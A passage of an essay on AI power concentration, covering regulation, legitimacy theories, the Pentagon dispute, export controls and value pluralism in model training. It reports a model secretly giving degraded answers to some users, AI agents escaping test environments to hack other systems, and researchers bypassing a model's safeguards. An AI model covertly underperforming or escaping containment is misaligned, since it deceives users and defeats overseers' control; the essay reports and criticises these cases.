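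People who work for none of the leading companies offer another comparison. Cotra points out that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from faster progress, so they might choose a different balance between safety and speed. But they also know much less than employees, which puts them at a disadvantage. Open models allow more scrutiny, as Chatham House argued in a defence of open-source AI from about 2024. But they don't show outsiders what a closed developer's models did during testing, where several of the 2026 incidents occurred.

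### Consequences large enough to matter

A startup cannot pay a fine larger than its assets, so raising the fine beyond that amount does not make it more careful. A large developer has income to pay fines from, a reputation to protect, and customers in many countries whose governments can restrict its sales.

The European Commission has had powers of this kind since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). By October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, how they test and contain their models. In December, Reuters,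 citing Bloomberg, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

These first steps may have exposed a gap in the law. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a finished product but not the experiments in which a developer first learns that a model is dangerous.

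The fines may also be too small to deter, though losing the European market would hurt a company far more. Three per cent of a year's turnover is eleven days' revenue. The law bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so it weighs less on companies that are growing fast. By August, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*. Even if it had earned at the end-of-year rate throughout 2025, the largest fine possible in 2026 would be about $280 million, or roughly a day and a half of revenue at August's rate.

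But a government may hesitate to use its strongest sanction on a company its economy depends on. Auditing offers a precedent. In 2002, American prosecutors won a criminal conviction against Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, and it collapsed, although the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. In 2005 KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges in return for $456 million and reforms. Many observers thought prosecutors were unwilling to leave big companies with only three auditors to choose from.

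The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that size doesn't always protect an AI developer from government restrictions. The controls barred all foreign users, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

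Much of the harm fell on Anthropic's customers. Kahn reports that the episode helped prompt the British government to examine how losing access to American frontier models would affect the country's economy and security. A government can suspend a careless developer with tolerable disruption if customers can switch to a comparable model, but if there is only one developer, it has to choose between punishing that developer and keeping the service. This seems to be the weakest point in the case for a single developer, because the lack of alternatives makes its conduct so important and also makes it harder to punish. Regulators could reduce the problem with penalties that leave the service running, such as replacing managers or stopping new training.

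### The argument about regulatory capture

Even a regulator with strong powers is of little use if the companies it oversees write the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Concentration could make this easier, since a few large firms each have a lot at stake, can coordinate, and employ most of the people a regulator would need to consult.

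This became a public quarrel after Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. He proposed mandatory testing by an independent third party for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated research and loss of human control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could stop its release. An order by President Trump earlier that month had only encouraged companies to share models with the government before release. Amodei compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed.

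Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and some did. Holger Mueller, an industry analyst, told SiliconANGLE that the proposal had "the foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market", though he admitted this would be difficult to prove. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller argued that only rich companies could afford the tests and staff needed to comply with complicated rules. He added that if the rules also suppressed open models, smaller firms that built on those models would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. He compared this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs.

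David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, also accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. In August, after another investor, Gavin Baker, criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei replied on X that the choice between regulating AI and distributing it widely was a false one. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the computing power it requires rather than regulation. He wrote that open weights help somewhat but shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He argued that the right rules could reduce the dangers and restrain frontier companies while leaving room for open models, and that institutions such as courts can decentralise power.

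Sacks answered that a regulator would leave models waiting for approval while China moved ahead. He called such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the agencies that license American drivers. He wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei is right that regulation and wide distribution can be combined. A law can limit what a large company does without giving its market to another large company. Kahn makes a similar point with restaurants, which must follow safety rules, yet thousands of them still compete. But the comparison favors Kahn's argument, because opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars. In an industry that already has few leaders, a rule that excluded even one or two challengers could significantly reduce competition.

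Amodei also supports a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerage firms fund and a government agency oversees. Such a body could ease the shortage of experts because it can pay more than governments usually do. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it is hard for any one of them to dominate it. Five frontier developers would be easier to inspect, but unless a similar body had other funding, it would depend on each of them for a large part of its budget, and its inspectors would find it harder to stay independent.

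### Who the rules would cover

The strength of the regulatory capture charge depends on which companies a rule would exempt. In August, Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported, including California's 2025 law SB 53, exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models.

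| Rule | Whom it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June proposal | Models above a compute threshold | Government can block or reverse a release |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | All providers, with extra duties usually starting at 10²⁵ operations and some exemptions for open models below that level | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and restrictions on sale |

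Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The ten-person startup in Miller's example would fall far below that threshold. So would nearly all university laboratories, although the Fudan analysis, which quotes Amodei's compute threshold, predicts that his proposal would hurt them. Compute gets cheaper every year, so the threshold would need regular revision to avoid eventually covering much smaller developers.

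The exemptions don't rebut the best version of Miller's argument, because they help less when a developer could challenge the leaders, such as a well-funded newcomer or a maker of large open-weight models. An open-weight developer would struggle to comply with a rule that lets the government reverse a release, because it can't recall the copies. A closed model might also pass a safety test because of filters on its developer's servers, while an equally capable open model would fail because its users can remove the filters. This difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit Anthropic, and small firms that build on open models could lose out even though the rule exempted them.

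Anthropic already does much of the testing that the rule would require. The Fudan analysis argues that the rule would therefore add little to Anthropic's costs and more to its competitors'. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the rule, but a company that had spent money on safety for good reasons would have the same incentive. Regulators can partly offset the difference in costs by funding the tests from a levy on revenue, so that smaller developers pay less.

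According to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in October, would override significant parts of state law and seems to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but he defended the company's record, saying it had made sacrifices that showed good faith, including supporting SB 53 and delaying Mythos.

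Sacks and Miller fear rules so strict that only Anthropic could comply, whereas Calvin objects that the draft would make it too hard to stop Anthropic. Exempting small companies does nothing about the problem Calvin describes. Legislators need experts to detect it by reading a technical bill and explaining what its wording would let the largest developers do. In this case the critics had to work from a leak.

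## Who has the right to decide

Even if the few developers submitted to inspection, obeyed a well-drafted law and made excellent decisions, many philosophers would say that something was still wrong. A surgeon who operates despite a patient's refusal wrongs that patient even if the operation succeeds. On this view, a developer may likewise have no right to make certain rules, even if the rules are good.

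To test this claim, imagine one careful developer with a billion users. Its staff write the rules that determine which requests its model refuses and how it treats disputed subjects, and they can change those rules overnight. The rules don't order anyone to do anything, but they limit what people can do with a tool they use every day.

### Good results as a title to rule

The philosopher Richard Arneson would see no defect here, provided the rules really are the best available. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he defends instrumentalism, the view that only results can justify political power. His argument runs roughly as follows:

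1. Nobody has a basic right to power over other people, and even a vote is a small share of such power.
2. A division of power is justified only if it serves people's rights and interests better than any feasible alternative.
3. If a few people would do this better than an electorate, they should rule.

Arneson thinks democracies usually do better in this comparison, so he isn't recommending rule by experts. The comparison also has to cover an arrangement for as long as it lasts, including what the next chief executive might do. An instrumentalist who admires a developer's current rules may therefore still want someone to be able to overrule the developer.

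Joseph Raz gave results a different role in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his "service conception", an authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. One person has authority over another if the other person would follow those reasons better by obeying than by relying on their own judgement. Raz later added the condition that deciding the matter well must be more important than deciding it for oneself.

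Authority of this kind varies by person and subject. Raz's example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to a government's authority on the safety of drugs. A developer's rule against helping to make nerve gas would pass his test easily, since everyone has strong reasons not to help with a poisoning. A broad filter on biology questions might pass for most users but fail for a virologist who can identify what is dangerous more reliably than the filter can. Users should probably decide for themselves whether to leave a marriage, however wise the model's advice. Raz's view therefore gives a careful developer authority over some users on some subjects. To have more authority, the developer would need different rules for different people, as Anthropic does when it gives vetted security teams a less restricted model.

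Stephen Darwall objects that Raz has explained when it is wise to obey, not when somebody has a right to be obeyed. You might save more for retirement by doing whatever a financial adviser says. That gives you a good reason to listen, but it doesn't give the adviser a right to your obedience, and you don't wrong anyone by ignoring the advice. The objection seems correct. A developer that knows best has a strong claim to be consulted, but it needs a further argument to show that it may impose its conclusions on people who disagree.

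### Equal standing

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that only an equal say can provide what is missing:

1. People who live under the same institutions share a common world, and everyone's interests in how it is arranged matter equally.
2. They disagree about what is just, and each person's judgement is fallible and biased towards the interests of people like themselves.
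3. A society should treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves.
4. If a few people decide for everyone, the rest can reasonably suspect that the few have mistaken their own interests for everybody's.
5. So people should have an equal say in the decisions that shape their common world.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which casts doubt on the assumption that the developer decides well. The staff might sincerely believe that their rules on medical advice or political arguments are neutral. Users with other religions or less money could see bias in the same rules, and could settle the matter only by trusting the staff. But Christiano's argument applies only to decisions that shape a common world. A developer's choice of programming languages hardly does that, though its rules on what a billion people can learn about an election probably do.

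Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None* (2014) and *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a complaint against being placed below somebody else, even if that person is unbiased. Giving everyone an equal say removes this complaint because nobody then has more control over the shared decision than anybody else. The complaint is weaker if those below can leave easily, or if the relationship covers only a small part of their lives. Kolodny's view may also explain why few people feel subordinate to the engineer who designs a public bridge. The engineer has more expertise, but works for a body that citizens control together.

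Arneson's view is still a serious objection to Christiano and Kolodny. If a developer's rules would prevent a pandemic that an elected body's rules would allow, it would be hard to tell the victims' families that equal standing was worth the deaths. Equal standing therefore can't be an absolute requirement. But Christiano and Kolodny need only the weaker and much more plausible claim that equal standing counts for something, so a small improvement in results wouldn't justify taking away everybody's say.

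### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's argument in *Republicanism* (1997) concerns freedom. It begins with a slave whose master is kind and never interferes:

1. The slave can do as he likes only for as long as the master is willing to let him.
2. A person whose choices depend on somebody else's goodwill in this way isn't free.
3. So the slave is unfree even though nobody interferes with him.
4. The same is true of anyone subject to another's unchecked power to interfere.

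Pettit calls this condition domination. The slave can end it only by gaining some control over the master's power or escaping from it, not by getting a better master.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the example frightens us because a kind master may turn cruel. If the chance of that is 2% each year, the chance that it happens within 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. That is a serious loss of expected freedom, and we don't need a special idea of domination to explain it. To isolate Pettit's claim, we have to imagine a master who will certainly stay kind. Many people then find the case less troubling, though most would still not want to be that slave, since everything he had would be a gift he had no right to demand. An objection therefore remains, but it is weaker than the example first suggests.

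The billion users are far better off than slaves. The developer can withhold its help but can't lock them up, and refusing to help someone isn't always interference. Refusal becomes more like interference when people have built their work around a model that its owner can take away. Pettit also counts misleading people about their options as interference, which makes secret rules worse than open ones.

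The table applies the five views to the careful developer and to an elected regulator that gets mediocre results.

| View | Careful developer, no alternative | Careful developer, several good alternatives | Mediocre elected regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arneson | Legitimate if no arrangement would do better | The same | Not if the developer would do better |
| Raz | Legitimate for users who would judge worse alone | The same | Legitimate only where obeying it helps |
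| Christiano | Illegitimate where the rules shape a common world | Less clear, since users share fewer rules | Legitimate within limits |
| Kolodny | Objectionable | Much less objectionable | Acceptable if citizens have an equal say |
| Pettit | Dominating | Less dominating | Acceptable if citizens can contest and control it |

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies the power of AI systems and the companies behind them, combines several of these concerns. In work including *Power and AI* (2022), he argues that power is justified only if it is used for a good purpose, through a fair procedure and by people with proper authorisation. A developer can meet the first requirement and fail the other two. Lazar also argues that those who govern through algorithms owe the public explanations, because a community can't authorise or correct power that it doesn't understand.

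Dario Amodei has conceded that he lacks authorisation. In a television interview in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered "No one. Honestly, no one". Angelo quotes him as saying that there was "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading such companies. Amodei still makes these decisions, though he sensibly concludes that the law should take some of them away from him.

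### A rule that users could not see

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a rule that failed Lazar's test of explanation. The rule appeared in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure that trains them, Fable would deliberately give worse answers without telling them, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). By contrast, people who asked dangerous questions about biology or hacking got a visible notice and an answer from a weaker model.

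The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and altering the model's internal activity while it worked, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it did not want to help those most willing to break the terms. It estimated that the rule would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

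Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the rule "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the view that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else doing such research. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, so Fable now openly passes such requests to an older model. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Mowshowitz thought only the secrecy was a mistake, since a company may legitimately stop rivals from using its product to build frontier models, even if its motive is partly commercial.

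Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a deeper objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. The problem, he argues, was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that it made a bad one. He accepts that many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system".

Taken literally, Konwinski's objection would also rule out ordinary business decisions. A company may normally decide what to sell and to whom, and nobody expects a car maker to design its competitors' engines. The objection becomes much stronger when he describes how few places remain where a researcher can work at the frontier. He says universities can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems built on their own discoveries. If a scientist can do certain research only with the help of a handful of companies,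 their terms of service start to work as rules about who may do science. The objection therefore becomes stronger with each developer that drops out.

Even without that argument, the secrecy fails almost every theory of legitimacy. Raz's authorities give people directions they can follow, but a user who doesn't know that Fable is holding back has received none. Pettit would call the secrecy interference, because it misled users about the tool they had. Only an instrumentalist could defend it, and Anthropic's apology suggests that even the company no longer thought the results justified it.

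The reversal shows that outsiders can influence a developer that has no duty to obey them. They had influence here because Anthropic had published the paragraph, the critics had large audiences, and customers could go elsewhere. An obscure researcher with a justified complaint about a rule nobody else had noticed would have had little chance of changing it.

### Consent and the freedom to leave

A developer's defenders can reply that nobody forces people to use its model, and that users accept the terms and can go elsewhere if they dislike the rules. David Hume answered a similar argument about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared a poor labourer who stays in his country to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea. Staying is evidence of consent only if a person has a reasonable alternative.

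How far the freedom to leave restrains a developer depends on its rivals. Suppose v₁ is what the best model is worth to a user, v₂ is the value of the next best, and k is the trouble of switching. The user will stay as long as the burden of the developer's rules is less than:

v₁ − v₂ + k

If the best model is worth $100 a month to a user, the next best is worth $90 and switching costs $5, the developer can impose rules that the user would pay up to $15 to avoid. If the next best is worth only $40, the limit rises to $65. With no alternative, it rises to $100, the model's full value. The user accepts the terms in all three cases, but acceptance is weaker evidence of consent when the alternatives are worse.

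In late 2026 the consent argument is still quite strong for ordinary users, because they can choose between several strong models, and open-weight models are close behind. It would be weakest if there were only one developer, which some arguments about racing and misuse favour. A defender of concentration can't easily use those arguments to justify having few developers and also appeal to users' freedom of choice.

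The freedom to leave doesn't help if every developer follows the same rule, whether because of a law, an agreement or imitation. It also doesn't help people who never chose a model. A patient doesn't accept the terms for the system a hospital uses to read scans, and a job applicant doesn't choose the employer's screening tool. Any consent from them would have to come through some public process.

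### Companies that already make weighty choices

Another reply is that companies have long made decisions with large effects on strangers. A drug company decides which diseases to study, and a newspaper decides which stories to print. Few people think the public should vote on these choices. On this view, critics who think AI developers are different need to explain why.

For 35 years, Americans arranged their lives by a rule that private railway companies had made without asking them. Before November 1883, towns across North America kept their own local times. The railway companies then divided the continent into four time zones, and many clocks struck noon twice on the day of the change. Angelo cites the change as an example of corporate power. Congress didn't put standard time into law until 1918.

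Few would call this a serious injustice, because the rule was public, applied equally to everyone and gave no official the power to treat one traveller differently from another. Towns could also keep their own time, and some did for years. An AI model's rules, by contrast, are much more detailed, touch on politics and private life, and depend on how the system interprets each request. When railways used their discretion over individual customers, by charging some more than others, Congress intervened with a law in 1887.

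Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) argues that many employers already govern their workers in ways people would never accept from a state, for example by punishing them for what they do outside work. On her view, we should examine more companies because they already hold such power. An AI developer needs more justification the more its discretion resembles a government's, though making important choices doesn't by itself make it illegitimate.

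### Emergency powers

The best defense of unelected developers is that an emergency leaves no time to ask permission. A passer-by may break a car window to save a child from the heat and explain later. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, it faced a danger that few officials yet understood, and no legislature could have written a law in time. It also withheld only its own product, so even a strict democrat could accept the restriction for a few months.

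An emergency justifies temporary power, so the people who hold that power must be unable to make it permanent. The Roman republic appointed a dictator for a stated task and for no more than six months, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar broke the limit. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), Clinton Rossiter argued that the people who would hold emergency powers should not decide when those powers begin or end. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposed that legislators vote every two months on whether to extend an emergency, with the required majority rising from 60% to 70% and then 80%. A minority of legislators could then end an emergency that the government wanted to continue.

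These limits suggest what a developer would have to accept in return for special powers. An outside body would confirm the danger, and the powers would lapse on a fixed date unless that body renewed them. The powers would cover only the stated danger, and the company would keep records so that others could judge its conduct afterwards. The company also shouldn't gain a lasting advantage from the powers. Anthropic's restrictions on rivals' research are hard to classify as powers of this kind, because they protected its commercial position as well as the public.

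The fixed end date is especially important for AI because the danger has no obvious end. Each new generation of models could be another reason to leave the same people in charge. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, although a law does let Congress end it.

Altman raised a related concern in an August 2026 interview, warning that fear of losing control of AI could itself leave it in a few hands. He said some people are so afraid that they feel a need to protect the world and would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He wanted people "to deeply control the future". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, interpreted his warning as a reference to Amodei, who wants stronger regulation.

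Altman is right about the temptation, because people who believe they are preventing a catastrophe can justify almost any power to themselves. But that doesn't mean regulation takes control away from the public. A law is one of the few ways people who don't run an AI company can affect what it does. Without one, OpenAI, where Altman is chief executive, decides the rules for its own closed models.

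### The Pentagon as an unwilling subject

In early 2026, the US military objected to a developer's control over the AI it used. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and the company refused. Hegseth then designated it a supply-chain risk and excluded its products from the department's systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials were alarmed that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights. They also cited a report that an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, though Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

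Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a post quoted by the federal appeals court in Washington. In September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges answered that it still shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version.

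The majority was interpreting a statute, but its reasoning resembles Pettit's. Depending on a company's goodwill is a problem for an army even if the company means well. If democratic authority matters anywhere, it surely matters in deciding how a country fights. It would be inconsistent to object that developers are unelected and then approve when one overrules an elected government.

But Anthropic had not overruled anyone. It had stated its terms openly, and the department was free to use another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could decline to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The designation went much further than declining to buy. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s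 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its conditions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On her account, the department was the one with the master's power, since a company could refuse its demands only as long as the Secretary chose to tolerate the refusal.

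A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Washington majority found no such retaliation. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that the department had included Anthropic in a $200 million contract in July 2025, when the company's views were already well known, and had acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

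Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it will probably agree. Judges heard this dispute and published reasons on both sides, but users of Claude have no comparable way to challenge Anthropic's rules.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

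The US government also made a decision about the general public's access to AI, with much less procedure. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department issued the order against foreign users that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern.

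Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports David Sacks's claim that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks considered the flaw serious, but Anthropic replied that it had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack that Fable had produced.

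The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied the order to all foreigners. It also questions whether answering a prompt exports anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but someone who chats with Fable never receives its weights or code. Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

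Rozenshtein found the legal theory at least plausible, because some of the model's answers might contain controlled information. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law covered it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

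Anthropic and the government settled the dispute by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to new models, and staff and computing power for joint research. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Users now face a stricter filter, but neither side had to consult them about the settlement.

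### Whether a government's decision cures the defect

An elected government does better than a company on Lazar's test of who holds power. American voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has that kind of control over a chief executive's decisions about a model. This is a real advantage, even under an administration that people dislike.

The June order did badly on the test of how power is used. An official's decision carries the public's authority only if the law gives that official the power to make it, and it was uncertain whether the law did so in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observed that nobody had explained why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and that private directives leave the public uninformed about the threat. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block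 unsafe models, as its proposed testing law would allow, but it wants a transparent process set out in statute. Congress could provide one, but it would have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk, who must prove it and how quickly a court can review an order.

Even a good statute wouldn't remove the worry about masters. Thomas Simpson pointed out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that any group strong enough to protect people from domination is also strong enough to dominate them. A government that can switch off a careless developer could use the same power against one that has annoyed it. Pettit answers that citizens can control their government through elections, courts and public protest. The strength of this answer depends on how well those checks work in practice. The courts examined the government's conduct at length in the Pentagon dispute, but in June users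 had already been without Fable for 18 days when the two sides settled.

The American government also can't consent on behalf of people it doesn't govern. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and the June order was directed at everyone else. Christiano's argument applies to a teacher in Nairobi as much as to one in Ohio, but only the teacher in Ohio can vote against the officials responsible. Moving the decision from Anthropic to Washington would replace one group of Americans the Nairobi teacher didn't elect with another, and the company at least wants to keep her as a customer. She might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model whose weights she can download, because neither Anthropic nor Washington could take it away.

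## Whether few developers means fewer values

Even if a developer had an undisputed right to set its model's rules, it would still have to choose them, and its choice could leave people with different values worse off. A teacher in Nairobi and a teacher in Ohio may disagree about how much children owe their parents, or how bluntly to correct a pupil. If both use the same model, the same company has shaped the advice they get. Critics of concentration often say this threatens pluralism, but they use the word for several objections that call for different remedies.

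### Berlin, Rawls and Mill on variety

Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that there are many real goods, such as liberty, equality and mercy, which often conflict and can't all be ranked on a single scale. Someone who gives up a career to care for a parent gains one good and loses another, and the loss is real even if the choice was right. A model that settled every such conflict in the same way, and presented its answer as correct, would hide that loss. Berlin wasn't a relativist, so his view allows a developer to refuse to help with a massacre. It also doesn't settle who should choose between goods. Applied to AI, his argument is mainly about how models handle these conflicts, which fifty developers could all do badly.

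John Rawls left open whether there is one true ranking. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that people who reason carefully will still disagree about religion and the good life, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. He concluded that no group may use the state's power to impose its full view of life on the rest. It may enforce only rules it can justify by reasons others could reasonably accept. Under this test, a group could enforce a rule against helping to make nerve gas but not one that treated religious belief as a delusion.

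Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and he thought churches and clubs could follow their own doctrines because members could leave. A small developer that trains a Catholic model is much like a church, but a single developer whose model every school, court and employer relied on would be more like a basic institution. This objection therefore gets stronger as the number of developers falls.

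In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people find better ways to live by trying different ones and comparing the results. His closest parallel to AI is his discussion of schools. He feared that a general state education would be "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", and would accept state schools only as one experiment among many. Mill would object to a single AI developer even if everyone shared its values, because having only one would make people less likely to discover what was wrong with those values.

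### How a company's values reach the user

A developer's values enter its model at several points. Many leading developers begin with a written specification of how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. The people who write these documents decide, for instance, when a model should give an opinion on a disputed question and when it should only describe the disagreement.

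The developer then trains the model on ratings. Paid raters, or another AI model that follows written rules, compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a "reward model" to predict these choices, and adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer also selects the raters and writes their instructions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that this method assumes an "average" human preference and treats disagreement as noise.

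Suppose users ask for feedback on a bad poem, and 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer while 40% prefer a gentle one. Before this training, the model gave each kind of answer half the time. In the standard method, a setting called β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If training works perfectly, the odds of a blunt answer become:

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds of a blunt answer are 1.5 to 1, so users get blunt answers 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and users get them 98% of the time. Published methods often use values of 0.1 or less. A preference that 40% of raters share can therefore almost vanish from the model's answers without anyone intending it.

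A second developer could restore the gentle answers if its raters preferred them. But if both companies hired similar raters and gave them similar instructions, users would get blunt answers from both models.

Some evidence suggests that ratings training has this kind of effect. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that the training a model usually gets after it has learned to predict text can narrow the range of its answers and make it harder to steer. A different training method improved both, so a developer could avoid some of this loss.

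Most people probably don't change a model's default behaviour, so the defaults may matter more than the available options. A business that builds on a model can usually change its tone and purpose, and users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but neither can change the limits the developer sets. *POW* (2025) mapped the political limits by telling models to take extreme positions and recording which views they still wouldn't express.

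### Whether one developer could serve everyone

A single developer could still serve people with many different values, much as one library can lend books by authors who disagree with each other. One model that adapts to its users might offer more variety than fifty that don't. Sorensen and colleagues describe three forms that this "pluralistic alignment" could take. The table shows how a model might respond under each form when a user asks whether her mother should move into a care home.

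| Form | What the model does | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Sets out all the reasonable answers | Which answers count as reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a viewpoint she chooses, such as a Confucian view of duty to parents | Which viewpoints she may choose |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a particular population would | Which population to match |

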